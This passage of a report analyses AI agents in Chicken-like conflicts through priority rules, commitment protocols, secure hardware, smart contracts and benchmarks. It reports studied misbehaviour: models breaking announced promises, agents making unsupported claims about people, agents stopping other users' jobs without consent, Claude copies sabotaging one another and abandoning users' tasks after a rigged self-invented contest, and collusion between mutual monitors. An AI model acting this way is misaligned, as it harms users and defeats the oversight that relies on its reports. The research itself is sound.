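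TCAS had given the two aircraft compatible instructions. The controller's instruction might also have kept them apart if the Boeing had stayed level. They collided because the two crews obeyed different authorities, as their training required. The Tupolev's manual gave the controller priority, while the Boeing's operator told its pilots to follow TCAS even against the controller. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German investigation agency BFU, lists incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the causes.

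In January 2001, two Japan Air Lines aircraft nearly collided after one followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend and the other followed an instruction to descend from TCAS, its onboard collision-avoidance system. The last-second manoeuvre that avoided a collision seriously injured nine people.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, then strengthened its procedures. Since November 2003 it has stressed that pilots must follow TCAS and never manoeuvre against it. In the United States, a controller who hears that a crew is responding to TCAS must not give instructions that contradict it.

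Engineers also changed the software so that version 7.1, published in 2008, can detect that one aircraft is not following its instruction and reverse the instruction to the other. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, reported as many as seven cases a year of the kind this change addresses. The reversal works because pilots can still change course. Two software agents that each send one final request can't change it afterward, so they need a rule beforehand for which authority comes first.

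### Locks and arbiters

Programmers often give one program priority over others with a lock, a marker that only one program can hold at a time. Anthropic used a simple lock for several copies of Claude working on the same code. Each copy claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, so that the others would leave that task alone.

Locks of this kind work only if agents use them correctly. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, at first let agents of equal status coordinate through a shared file with a lock. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, or changed the file without taking it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then had the system reject any change based on out-of-date information, which was simpler and more robust. Even so, the agents avoided difficult tasks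 until Cursor divided them into planners and workers.

An arbiter that controls the resource can do more than keep order. Suppose that the cluster itself handles two competing claims to the reserve, in one of three ways:

| If both agents claim the reserve | Payoff to each from claiming | Each agent's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims go through | −*L* | Depends on what it expects |
| One claim, chosen at random, goes through | 4.5 on average | Claim |
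| Neither claim goes through | 6 | Claim |

In the second and third cases, an agent does better by claiming the reserve no matter what the other does. Claiming gives 7 instead of 6 if the other leaves the reserve alone, and if the other also claims it, 4.5 (second case) or 6 (third case) instead of 2. Neither agent has to predict the other, and they can't crash. In the third case, both get the payoff of mutual swerving, which no equilibrium of ordinary Chicken gives them both.

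An owner who controls the resource can therefore remove the selection problem. Where nobody controls it, designers have to rely on the agents to follow the rule. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested this in the Dining Philosophers puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked in 90% of simultaneous runs. They told even-numbered agents to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to reach for the left. None of the 20 runs then ended in deadlock, although with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 16%. Three rounds of discussion before each move worked equally well but took four to five times as many calls to the model, while a single round barely helped.

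### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

A more radical solution is to have one agent act for all the users. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared such a coordinator with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios in four settings where the users' requests competed for something scarce. The table shows results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message one another:

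| What the users shared | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI computing | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two rows show the value of the work completed as a share of the best possible. The third shows the share of urgent cases in which the clinic both saw the urgent patient in time and rebooked the displaced one. In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did. Teams that couldn't exchange messages did far worse with the computing budget, reaching 7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5.

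The merge queue is the best test of a priority rule. Four users each wanted a code change merged, and there was not enough time for all of them. When a team merged any two changes, the more valuable one went first only 19–49% of the time, compared with 97–100% for the coordinator. The researchers then told the agents the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent, which dropped the last change from the queue in its first message. Both models reached 97%, better than their coordinators. Opus 5 did about as well with the priority order and no lead. The test used only three scenarios, but it suggests that a known order can replace most of what a central agent provides.

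Putting one agent in charge did not always help. In the group bookings, the researchers reran cases in which Opus 5 teams had failed to honour the request. When only a lead could complete the booking, 47% of reruns succeeded, compared with 46% with no change. When the system blocked the booking until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded. These teams seem to have failed mainly because agents acted before they had the information they needed.

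These agents could talk and act many times, so a mistake matters less than it would in a single move of Chicken. A coordinator also needs to see everyone's requests, and everyone has to trust it to weigh them fairly. Competing companies may be unwilling to share their requests or to trust the coordinator.

### Markets and shared infrastructure

A fixed order ignores how much each agent needs priority on a particular occasion. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes auctions in which every user starts with the same amount of a special currency and agents bid for resources such as computing power or early slots in a queue. An agent could also yield in return for a payment and spend the money on something its user cares about more. In the Chicken table, the agent that dares gets 5 more than the agent that swerves, so a payment of 2.5 would leave both with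 4.5.

Equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may use better strategies, and that an auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to bid for them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes the shared systems that such arrangements would need, including common message protocols, devices that make commitments binding, and separate channels for agents' traffic where operators could enforce rules. These systems become more useful as more agents adopt them, but they are far from complete. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers have converged most on credentials that identify an agent, which are the least that a rule giving priority to a particular agent would need.

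### Ordering commitments by time

Boomerang is a proposed protocol for agents that are already in a commitment race. It gives them time to discover that their commitments conflict, and a rule for who should back down. It has three basic rules:

1. A commitment remains tentative for a fixed period after an agent publishes it. It becomes binding at the end of that period, called its *freeze time*.
2. Before the freeze time, the agent decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment, and submits this decision in a sealed form that others can check later. It reveals the decision after the freeze time. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent has good reason to keep it secret.
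3. The decision may depend on another agent's decision only if the other commitment has an earlier freeze time.

In the protocol's example, Alice and Bob play Chicken. If both dare, each loses 100. If only one dares, that player gains 10 and the other loses 20. Alice commits to Dare one second after the start. Bob, who has not seen this, commits to Dare a second later. Commitments stay tentative for one minute, so Alice's freezes at 1:01 and Bob's at 1:02. Only Bob can make his decision depend on hers.

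At 0:53, Bob seals a decision to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers. At 0:55, Alice seals a decision to keep hers. Both reveal their decisions after the freeze times, and Alice dares and Bob swerves. Without the protocol, the same two commitments would have led to a crash.

Bob's conditional decision is his best response to whatever Alice has decided. He swerves if she dares, and he dares if she has withdrawn her commitment and swerves. Alice can work this out, so she does best to keep her commitment. The order of the freeze times thus selects one of the two safe equilibria.

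A fourth rule lets Alice and Bob improve on this outcome. An agent with a later freeze time can let an earlier commitment depend on its own. Bob could then offer a deal in which both stop, he publicly admits that Alice is the braver driver, and he pays her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

Agents would still race to publish first, but losing the race would be much less dangerous. In the earlier model of a race with a delay of 0.1 and *L* = 100, the agents crashed 19% of the time and each had an expected payoff of −15.36. If both follow Boomerang, one always dares and the other always swerves, so their average payoff is 4.5.

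The protocol needs a system, such as the Ethereum blockchain or an international body, that establishes when each agent published its commitment. Committing there must also be easier or more credible than committing elsewhere, or agents will make immediate commitments outside the system. An agent might also get around the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and paying a trusted third party to seal it. Bob might keep his commitment to Dare even though he committed second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Boomerang's designer treats these as open problems.

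### Who gains from the rule

An agent that must always yield gets a payoff of 2 each time, which it could guarantee without any rule by always swerving. It therefore has no reason to help set up the rule, although obeying is its best choice once everyone else does. Rotating priority gives such an agent something to gain. Designers can also agree on the rule before anyone knows whom it will favour.

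The companies that build the infrastructure may still write rules that suit themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of advertising-funded businesses, which might prefer protocols that make it hard for agents to block adverts.

A rule based on need also gives agents a reason to exaggerate their need. In the group bookings that Paliskara and colleagues studied, a judge model found that agents made unsupported claims about people in 58% of team runs with Opus 5 and 53% with Sonnet 5. Auctions discourage exaggeration by making a high bid expensive. A rule based on fixed identifiers doesn't depend on claims of need, but an agent that can register repeatedly might collect identities until it gets one with priority. Credentials that tie each agent to a verified owner would make this harder.

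### When two rules meet

Suppose two companies bring their own rules to a shared cluster. One gives priority by registration date and the other by job size. If the rules are unrelated and each gives its own company priority half the time, both agents will claim priority and crash in a quarter of their meetings.

The simplest remedy is to attach the rule to the resource instead of the agent. Drivers follow the traffic law of the country they are in, and agents could follow the rule of whoever runs the cluster they are using. Where a resource has no owner, some common body has to set the rule. Setting it can be slow even when everyone wants to avoid a crash. Airlines had been using TCAS in regular service for 12 years when the aircraft collided over Überlingen.

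### Agents that refuse to join

A strong agent may do better without a rule. If others always yield to it, it gets 7 each time, compared with an average of 4.5 under rotating priority. Something similar happened with the shared computing budget, where GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never. Runs with interference usually produced more valuable work overall, so a designer who looked only at the total might encourage it.

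The fix in TCAS version 7.1 would make this problem worse in Chicken. When one pilot ignores an instruction, the system directs the other aircraft out of the way. This is sensible in aviation, where nobody gains by causing a near-collision. But an agent in Chicken that knew others would always make way could ignore the rule on purpose and get the payoff of 7.

Members could instead exclude agents that break the rule. A strong agent would then have a reason to join if membership were worth more to it than the 2.5 it gives up at each meeting. Members could also punish agents that commit outside the system, but punishing reduces the punisher's own payoff, so each member would prefer to leave it to the others.

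After an airliner and a private plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, the US Congress passed a law requiring the collision-avoidance system TCAS on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats, with a final deadline at the end of 1993. The law also covered foreign airlines, because Congress could bar them from US airspace if they refused.

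## Whether a commitment can be seen and checked before it binds

A rule of priority works without either agent learning what the other has chosen. But committing first, conditional commitments and most safe Pareto improvements all require an agent to see the other's commitment in time, understand it and believe it. If column can't see row's commitment to Dare, the game is still simultaneous, and row has only lost its chance to swerve.

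Some people expect code, hardware and contracts to make AI agents' commitments easier to check than people's, but others doubt that anyone can verify what an agent built on a neural network will do.

### When the follower may have misread the leader

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's view of the leader's action can remove the advantage of moving first. Suppose row and column each book a large or a small block of machines, with these payoffs:

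| | Column books small | Column books large |
|---|---|---|
| **Row books large** | 4, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **Row books small** | 5, 1 | 2, 3 |

Row gets 1 more by booking small than by booking large, whatever column does. So if they book simultaneously, row books small, column books large, and row gets 2. If row books first and column sees the booking, row can book large. Column's best reply is then to book small, and row gets 4.

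Now suppose that column gets a false report of row's booking 1% of the time. If column is certain that row books large, it treats any report of a small booking as an error and books small anyway. Row can then switch to small without changing column's reply, and get 5. So row booking large for certain can't be part of an equilibrium. The only remaining pure-strategy equilibrium is the one from the simultaneous game, which gives row 2.

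Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ignoring mixed strategies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the example above, row books large 99% of the time and small 1% of the time. A report of a small booking is then as likely to be true as false, so column can't dismiss it and responds by booking large about 34% of the time. Row's expected payoff is 3.99, almost the full 4. Van Damme and Hurkens also give a theory of equilibrium selection that picks this equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the reply to games with more players. They found that, except for special payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium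 outcome of the game with a little noise.

In a laboratory test, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted either. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that a small cost of observing the leader can, like noise, make commitment worthless, because a follower who is sure what the leader did won't pay to look. An agent that must spend computing time reading another's code faces such a cost. Commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

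Noise has a different effect in Chicken, where the leader's favourite outcome is already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. That equilibrium survives, but so does the opposite one, in which row, the leader, swerves and column dares whatever it sees, because column takes any report that row has committed to Dare for a mistake. Committing first then no longer determines who yields, and the agents again face the problem of selecting an equilibrium.

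In practice, column would have to be almost certain beforehand that row would swerve to ignore the report. With *L* = 100 and reports that are wrong 1% of the time, column should swerve on a report of Dare even if it previously gave row only a 1 in 10,000 chance of daring.

### Threats need less proof than promises

Column is so easily persuaded because, with *L* = 100, it should dare only if it is at least 99% sure that row will swerve. A threat can therefore work even if column mostly disbelieves it, but a promise to swerve helps column only if column is almost certain that row will keep it.

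This makes bluffing attractive. If agents can announce a commitment to Dare without penalty, an agent that has made no commitment will announce one too. Both agents then announce Dare, and neither learns anything about which will yield. Agents need reliable checks to expose bluffs and to make promises of restraint believable.

### Published code

You can tell what a program will do from its code if the program is simple enough to analyse. Duclaux and colleagues settled a long-open case of this kind. One program dares unless it can prove that the other swerves, and its opponent swerves unless it can prove that the first dares. The first dares and the second swerves, whatever limit on proof length the two programs share.

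The outcome of an interaction between two programs can be unknown even when their complete code is visible. Some programs take their default action only because a search for a proof fails, and a proof that the search fails may be too long for the other program to find. Whether a short enough proof exists is an open problem in logic. Because of this problem, two pairings remain unresolved among the eight programs in the main set that Duclaux and colleagues studied.

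An agent that reads its opponent's code must also know that the published code is what will run. Duclaux and colleagues say that an agent has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently. They prove that if both agents can do this, the program game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the original game. Mutual swerving, which readable programs made possible, is then no longer an equilibrium.

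Testing an agent's program doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep its commitment, because it can pass every test and still act differently on an input outside the tests. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real encounter.

### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. It gives outsiders cryptographic proof of which code is running inside, through a process called *remote attestation*. Schlegel and Sun (2025) report in *Conditional Recall* that running language models this way on Nvidia's Hopper chips slows them by no more than 7%. In the cluster example, column could check that row's published program is the one that will send the request at midnight.

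Such hardware can also run *one-time programs*, which execute once and then delete their secrets, so an agent's owner could not keep rerunning a lottery until it gave the result they wanted.

Schlegel and Sun list attacks that can get around this protection by inferring secrets from a chip's timing, its memory use, or the instructions it runs ahead of time. An attacker who learned a sealed decision this way could respond to it before it was supposed to be visible. Attestation also identifies a program without showing how it will behave, so if the program is a neural network, column knows which network it faces but not whether it will dare.

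Schlegel and Sun mainly study another use, proving that an agent has forgotten something. People can't prove this, but a language model can run as separate instances, and secure hardware can guarantee that one instance's information is deleted. They model forgetting as a pill that a player can take in view of the others. For example, a seller could let a buyer's agent inspect a secret, knowing that the agent will forget it if the buyer declines to pay.

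In Chicken, the pill could make matters worse. If column proves before row moves that it will forget whatever row does, row gains nothing by committing first. This protects column from threats, but it also makes the game simultaneous again. The pill is a verifiable version of the driver's blindfold, and an agent with hardware that can prove its commitments can use it just as well to prove that it won't respond to another agent's commitment.

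### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and no single party can rewrite. It can hold deposits and pay them out under fixed terms. Suppose two agents in Chicken each deposit 1.5, and an agent loses its deposit if it dares. Daring against an agent that swerves now gives 5.5 instead of 7, which is less than the 6 from swerving. Each agent now does better by swerving whatever the other does, so both swerve and get 6.

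Any deposit above 1 is enough to guarantee restraint, however bad the crash. An agent that wants to commit itself to Dare must put more than 2 + *L* at stake, so restraint takes a much smaller deposit. The contract should take effect only if both agents pay in, because an agent that deposits alone gives the other a reason to dare. An agent that expects to get 7 anyway may refuse to sign.

Anyone can check the contract's terms and confirm that it holds the money. But the contract can't observe the cluster, so someone has to report which agents claimed the reserve. If the reporter is mistaken or bribed, the wrong agent could lose its deposit. A third party might also offer to repay the deposit of an agent that claims the reserve.

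Timing is another weakness of blockchain commitments. Schlegel and Sun point out that the sender of a blockchain transaction doesn't know where the network will place it in the order. Two agents that publish commitments at nearly the same moment may not know which came first until the network has recorded both.

### A model's weights

The *weights* of a neural network are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but they see how it behaves only on the inputs they try. The real input may contain a message nobody anticipated, and many models also choose their words partly at random. Nobody can yet prove from a large model's weights how it will behave on every possible input. Duclaux and colleagues expect tools for studying a network's internal computation to help agents predict one another, but their own experiments use short,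 hand-written programs.

Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by having a short conventional program approve or block each request the model proposes. For example, the program might block any claim to the reserve on odd dates. If secure hardware attests the program and the cluster accepts requests only from it, the other agent doesn't need to understand the model. This works for rules that a short program can apply. A rule such as "yield if the other job is more urgent" needs judgment, so the other agent would again have to understand the model that applies it.

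### Partial transparency and collusion

Agents will often have only partial knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues tested how much they need to know to cooperate, using eight programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got −1.

Each program received a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. It cooperated if there was a combined probability of at least α, its level of caution, that the opponent was one it would cooperate with had it known their identity. Transparency was the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed, from 0 to 1. The information made it hard to tell apart programs that behave alike in one version, and programs with similar code in the other.

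They then calculated the equilibria at 101 levels of transparency and simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium in the version based on behaviour:

| Caution, α | Transparency needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

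The shift to cooperation was abrupt. With α = 0.8, every simulated population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations almost always defected, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. The code-based version also had sharp thresholds, and at α = 0.5 a transparency of 0.07 was enough for cooperation.

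These results assume that programs can't find the proofs whose length is an open problem. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

Cooperation between agents can also be harmful. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation to model collusion, as when two AI systems that are supposed to report each other's misconduct both keep quiet. The agents in the cluster example could use their knowledge of each other to avoid a crash, but also to keep a third company off the machines. A designer who makes agents transparent to one another may therefore want to limit that transparency to the commitments that prevent crashes.

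The thresholds probably don't carry over to Chicken, where a program that dares whenever it doubts its opponent risks a crash. The experiment is weaker evidence for how much transparency agents need than for the claim that a small increase in transparency can completely change the outcome.

### Whether language models keep their promises

Language models often break their word when nothing binds them to it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models publicly announce a choice and then make their actual choice in six kinds of one-shot game. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. In most of these departures, the models' written reasoning showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise.

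That figure is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it seems. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves and told the models to maximise their outcome. Some broken promises also helped everyone, as when a player announced that it would not volunteer and then volunteered because nobody else was going to.

A companion study let the models write their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put five copies of a model in a group for ten rounds. In each round the agents planned privately, announced an action in turn, and then chose in secret. Of the six games, the Volunteer's Dilemma is the most like Chicken. A volunteer gets 0, and the others get 1 if at least one player volunteers, but everyone gets −5 if nobody does. There were 20 groups per model:

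| Model | Promises broken | Average payoff, all rounds | Average payoff, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | −0.73 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9% | −1.39 | −5.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.7% | −0.38 | −5.00 |

All three models did worse than if every agent had always volunteered. When the agents talked before the first round, about 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents promised to volunteer. No agent of either model then did, which is the equivalent of a crash in every one of their groups.

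Reading the agents' private plans would have helped predict broken promises in this game for some models but not others. Llama had already planned most of the promises it broke, but GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its own, because it usually changed its decision after planning. Even a perfect view of an agent's intentions can therefore miss a broken promise if it comes before the agent's final decision.

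Agents kept their promises more often when doing so benefited them. In the Weakest Link game, each player's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so agents that expect high effort from the others do best by matching it. Claude kept all 1,000 of its promises in this game, but GPT-5.2 still broke 15.3% of its promises and Llama broke 25%.

Mixing models caused another problem. In a game where five diners split the bill equally, each gains by ordering the expensive dish. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama tended to act as if the others' announcements were binding, and Claude did not. Newer models have since replaced the models tested, but agents from different developers may still disagree about what an announcement means.

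An agent can also promise something it has no means of doing. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". When four small open-weight models had no tools and no information about their set-up, they made an impossible promise or falsely claimed that the task was done in 45.9% of their replies. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, although that model also judged the replies.

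These were promises to users, but the check would work between agents too. An agent can act later only if it has the necessary tools and will run again, so another agent that knows the set-up can tell right away when a promise can't be kept.

### What measurement would settle the question

None of these studies tests whether one agent can verify another's commitment and act on it in a single, irreversible game. A suitable experiment would have agents from different developers play Chicken with a severe penalty for crashing. Some agents would see only an announcement of the other's commitment, some would see readable code, and some would see an attested program that controls the final request. In each case, some of the commitments should be false.

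The experimenters would then measure how often agents yield to real commitments and to false ones, and how often committed agents do what they committed to. If attested programs do well on all three measures and announcements don't, the optimists are right that the device matters more than the model's honesty. If agents still misread commitments they could have checked, the sceptics' doubts apply to the agents doing the checking as well as to neural networks.

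With *L* = 100, promises to swerve must fail less than once in 103 times. To establish this with 95% confidence, researchers would need to see 308 independent promises with no failures. With *L* = 1,000, they would need about 3,000. The agents must also be unable to tell these trials from real encounters, or they might keep their promises only during tests.

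## How current AI agents behave in Chicken-like conflicts

Language models usually swerve when someone describes a game of Chicken and asks them for a choice. They show much less restraint when they have a task to finish and other agents are in the way, or when they lead rival powers in a simulated crisis. They are also more likely to dare when they expect the other side to swerve, as game theory predicts.

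### Choices in written scenarios

*GT-HarmBench* contains 1,535 short scenarios, of which 379 are versions of Chicken. The researchers started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. They had GPT-5.1 pick out the 604 that involved strategic interaction, match each to one or more of six simple games, and write a scenario for every match. GPT-5.1 then graded the scenarios for realism and correct game structure, and the researchers kept the 85% that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both. As a check, two members of the team sorted 30 scenarios into the six games from the text alone and agreed on 26.

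Each scenario has two versions of about 300 words, one for each side. Both describe a dilemma in the first person and explain the possible outcomes without numbers or technical terms. The same model answered each version separately, and the main score is the share of answer pairs that produced the highest possible total payoff. Across 15 models, this score averaged 77% in Chicken and 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

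In Chicken, agents can score well even when only one side swerves. In 6% of the benchmark's Chicken scenarios, the total payoff is highest when one side dares and the other swerves, and in another 33% this outcome ties with both sides swerving. Two other measures in the benchmark distinguish these outcomes more clearly. One counts the pairs of actions that are best for the worse-off side, which in Chicken means that both swerve. The other counts pure equilibria, in which one side dares and the other swerves.

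| Model | Both swerve | One dares | Crash or unreadable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% |
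| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 17% | 15% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| Qwen3 30B | 36% | 27% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% |

The last column is the remainder after the other two, so it overstates crashes for models that often gave unreadable answers. Qwen3 30B is the clearest case, since its score across all six games rises from 33% to 43% without those answers.

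Most of these models avoid crashes because both players swerve, which is not an equilibrium. Only 13% of all pairs reached a safe equilibrium. A model that almost always swerves is easy to exploit. The payoffs behind the scenarios range from −10 to 10, and in the Chicken table with *L* = 10, daring has the higher expected payoff whenever the opponent dares less than one time in 13 (7.7%). GPT-5.2 dared in at most about 3% of its choices, so an opponent that knew its record should dare.

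The models seem to swerve mainly out of caution, which is enough on its own to explain why both swerve. Another model classified the written reasoning of four of the models and found arguments about preventing a catastrophe more often in Chicken than in any other game. Across all the games, reasoning about the model's own payoff was 27 percentage points more common when a pair failed to reach the highest combined payoff than when it succeeded.

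### When a model expects the other side to swerve

The researchers also tried five interventions on six of the models. They added a few sentences to each scenario, in four styles of wording, that recommended or promised the action leading to a good outcome for both sides, which in Chicken was normally Swerve. The interventions existed only in the prompt, so nothing bound either side and no money changed hands.

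| Intervention | What the prompt told each side | Best choice in Chicken if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The other side says it will swerve | Dare |
| Contract | A binding contract commits the other side to swerve | Dare |
| Mediator | An independent mediator privately recommends swerving | Depends on what the other side will do |
| Penalty | Both sides have signed a contract that penalises them for daring | Swerve, if the penalty is above 1 |
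| Payment | The other side will pay you to swerve | Swerve, if the payment is above 1 |

Every intervention raised the average score across all six games from a baseline of 62%. Contracts added 3 percentage points and mediators added 31. In Chicken, however, contracts raised the share of crashes from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%.

This follows from the payoffs, because both sides read in the prompt that the other would swerve and so had a reason to dare. The same sentence would have helped in the Stag Hunt, where trust encourages cooperation.

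These crashes happened because each side believed a promise that did not bind the other. A binding contract would have prevented them. If it had bound only one side to swerve, the other would have dared, which is a safe but unfair equilibrium, and if it had bound both, both would have swerved. Two companies that each publish an unenforced promise to swerve could create the same situation, and an agent that believed the other company's promise would be more dangerous than one that ignored it.

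With a mediator, the models reached the best total payoff in about 93% of all scenarios. Even if every failure had been in Chicken, which is unlikely, they would have succeeded in about 72% of the Chicken scenarios, compared with at most 62% with contracts. The mediator may have worked better than contracts because its advice doesn't cover what the other side will do.

Advice that always tells both sides to swerve is not a correlated equilibrium. The models did not know the odds, so they may have done well because they deferred to an expert. That deference would not last among agents that can inspect the mediator.

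### Contracts and mediators that take effect

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts and mediators that actually changed the game. Six models played one another in every combination in four games, none of which was Chicken. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which each player gains by letting the others contribute to something that benefits everyone.

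Before each game, every agent proposed a contract or a mediator, and the agents voted on the proposals. The winning contract moved payoffs from one player to another depending on what they did, and agents could still reject it. The winning mediator acted for any player that delegated its choice, following rules everyone could read. For comparison, agents also played repeatedly, either with the same partner or with changing partners whose past behaviour they could see.

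In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Changing partners, with their partners' histories too | 0.23 | – |
| Changing partners, with their own histories only | 0.32 | – |
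| Same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best here and worst in GT-HarmBench, probably because these contracts changed the choosing agent's own payoffs, while in GT-HarmBench the agent was only told in the prompt that the other side was bound.

A contract of this kind would work in Chicken much like a forfeited deposit. If an agent that dared while the other swerved had to pay the other more than 1, both would swerve and neither would have to pay.

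Getting both agents to accept a contract would be harder in Chicken than in CoopEval's games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish agent expects mutual defection without a contract, so it gains by signing. But a Chicken player that expects the other to give way would be trading a payoff of 7 for a payoff of 6.

A mediator would also be riskier in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It could swerve for both agents if both delegated, and dare for an agent that delegated alone, so each agent would do best to delegate if the other did. But GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. If only one agent delegates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players just lose the benefits of cooperation, but in Chicken the mediator would dare against an agent that might also dare, causing a crash.

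### Copies with incompatible tasks

A model can learn from the text of a GT-HarmBench scenario that it is in a conflict and what each outcome would mean, but agents at work have to discover this themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program on a shared server in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. They worked for up to four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

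This conflict resembles Chicken with three players. Each agent does best if the others give way, and if all three persist, none can finish. All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by outcome. Some episodes ended in a truce, where all the agents agreed on a way to stop. Some ended by force, where one agent shut the others out, or by passivity, where all but one gave up. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

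The 98% figure is encouraging, but it does not mean that Mythos 5 avoided conflict that often. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then reversed its actions, after which the agents reached a truce. These agents could communicate, undo their actions and try again, whereas in a single irreversible game of Chicken the first clash would have decided the outcome.

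In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a contest they invented themselves, which broke the symmetry between them. Each would build its version, and the best-performing language would win. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost to the one working in Rust and abandoned their users' instructions, although nothing forced them to keep the agreement.

The Rust agent looked for contest measures that would seem fair to the others but were likely to favour Rust. This is the same problem as bargaining over a weighted coin, except that here the weighting was hidden. Users may also object to an agent that gives up their task because it lost a contest they never agreed to, even if the contest prevented something worse.

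Another Anthropic experiment resembles the shared cluster example. Agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic attributes failures like this partly to how alike the agents are. When 30 agents on the same model started a software project at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. Agents with different histories and instructions would probably vary more.

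Agents can also avoid clashes by working separately. When groups of up to 80 agents built a computer game together, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had few conflicts, mostly because each agent kept to its own files. This resembles the bourgeois rule, in which the owner of a territory has priority. Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

### Threats and yielding in simulated crises

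In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced an intended action, which it did not have to carry out.

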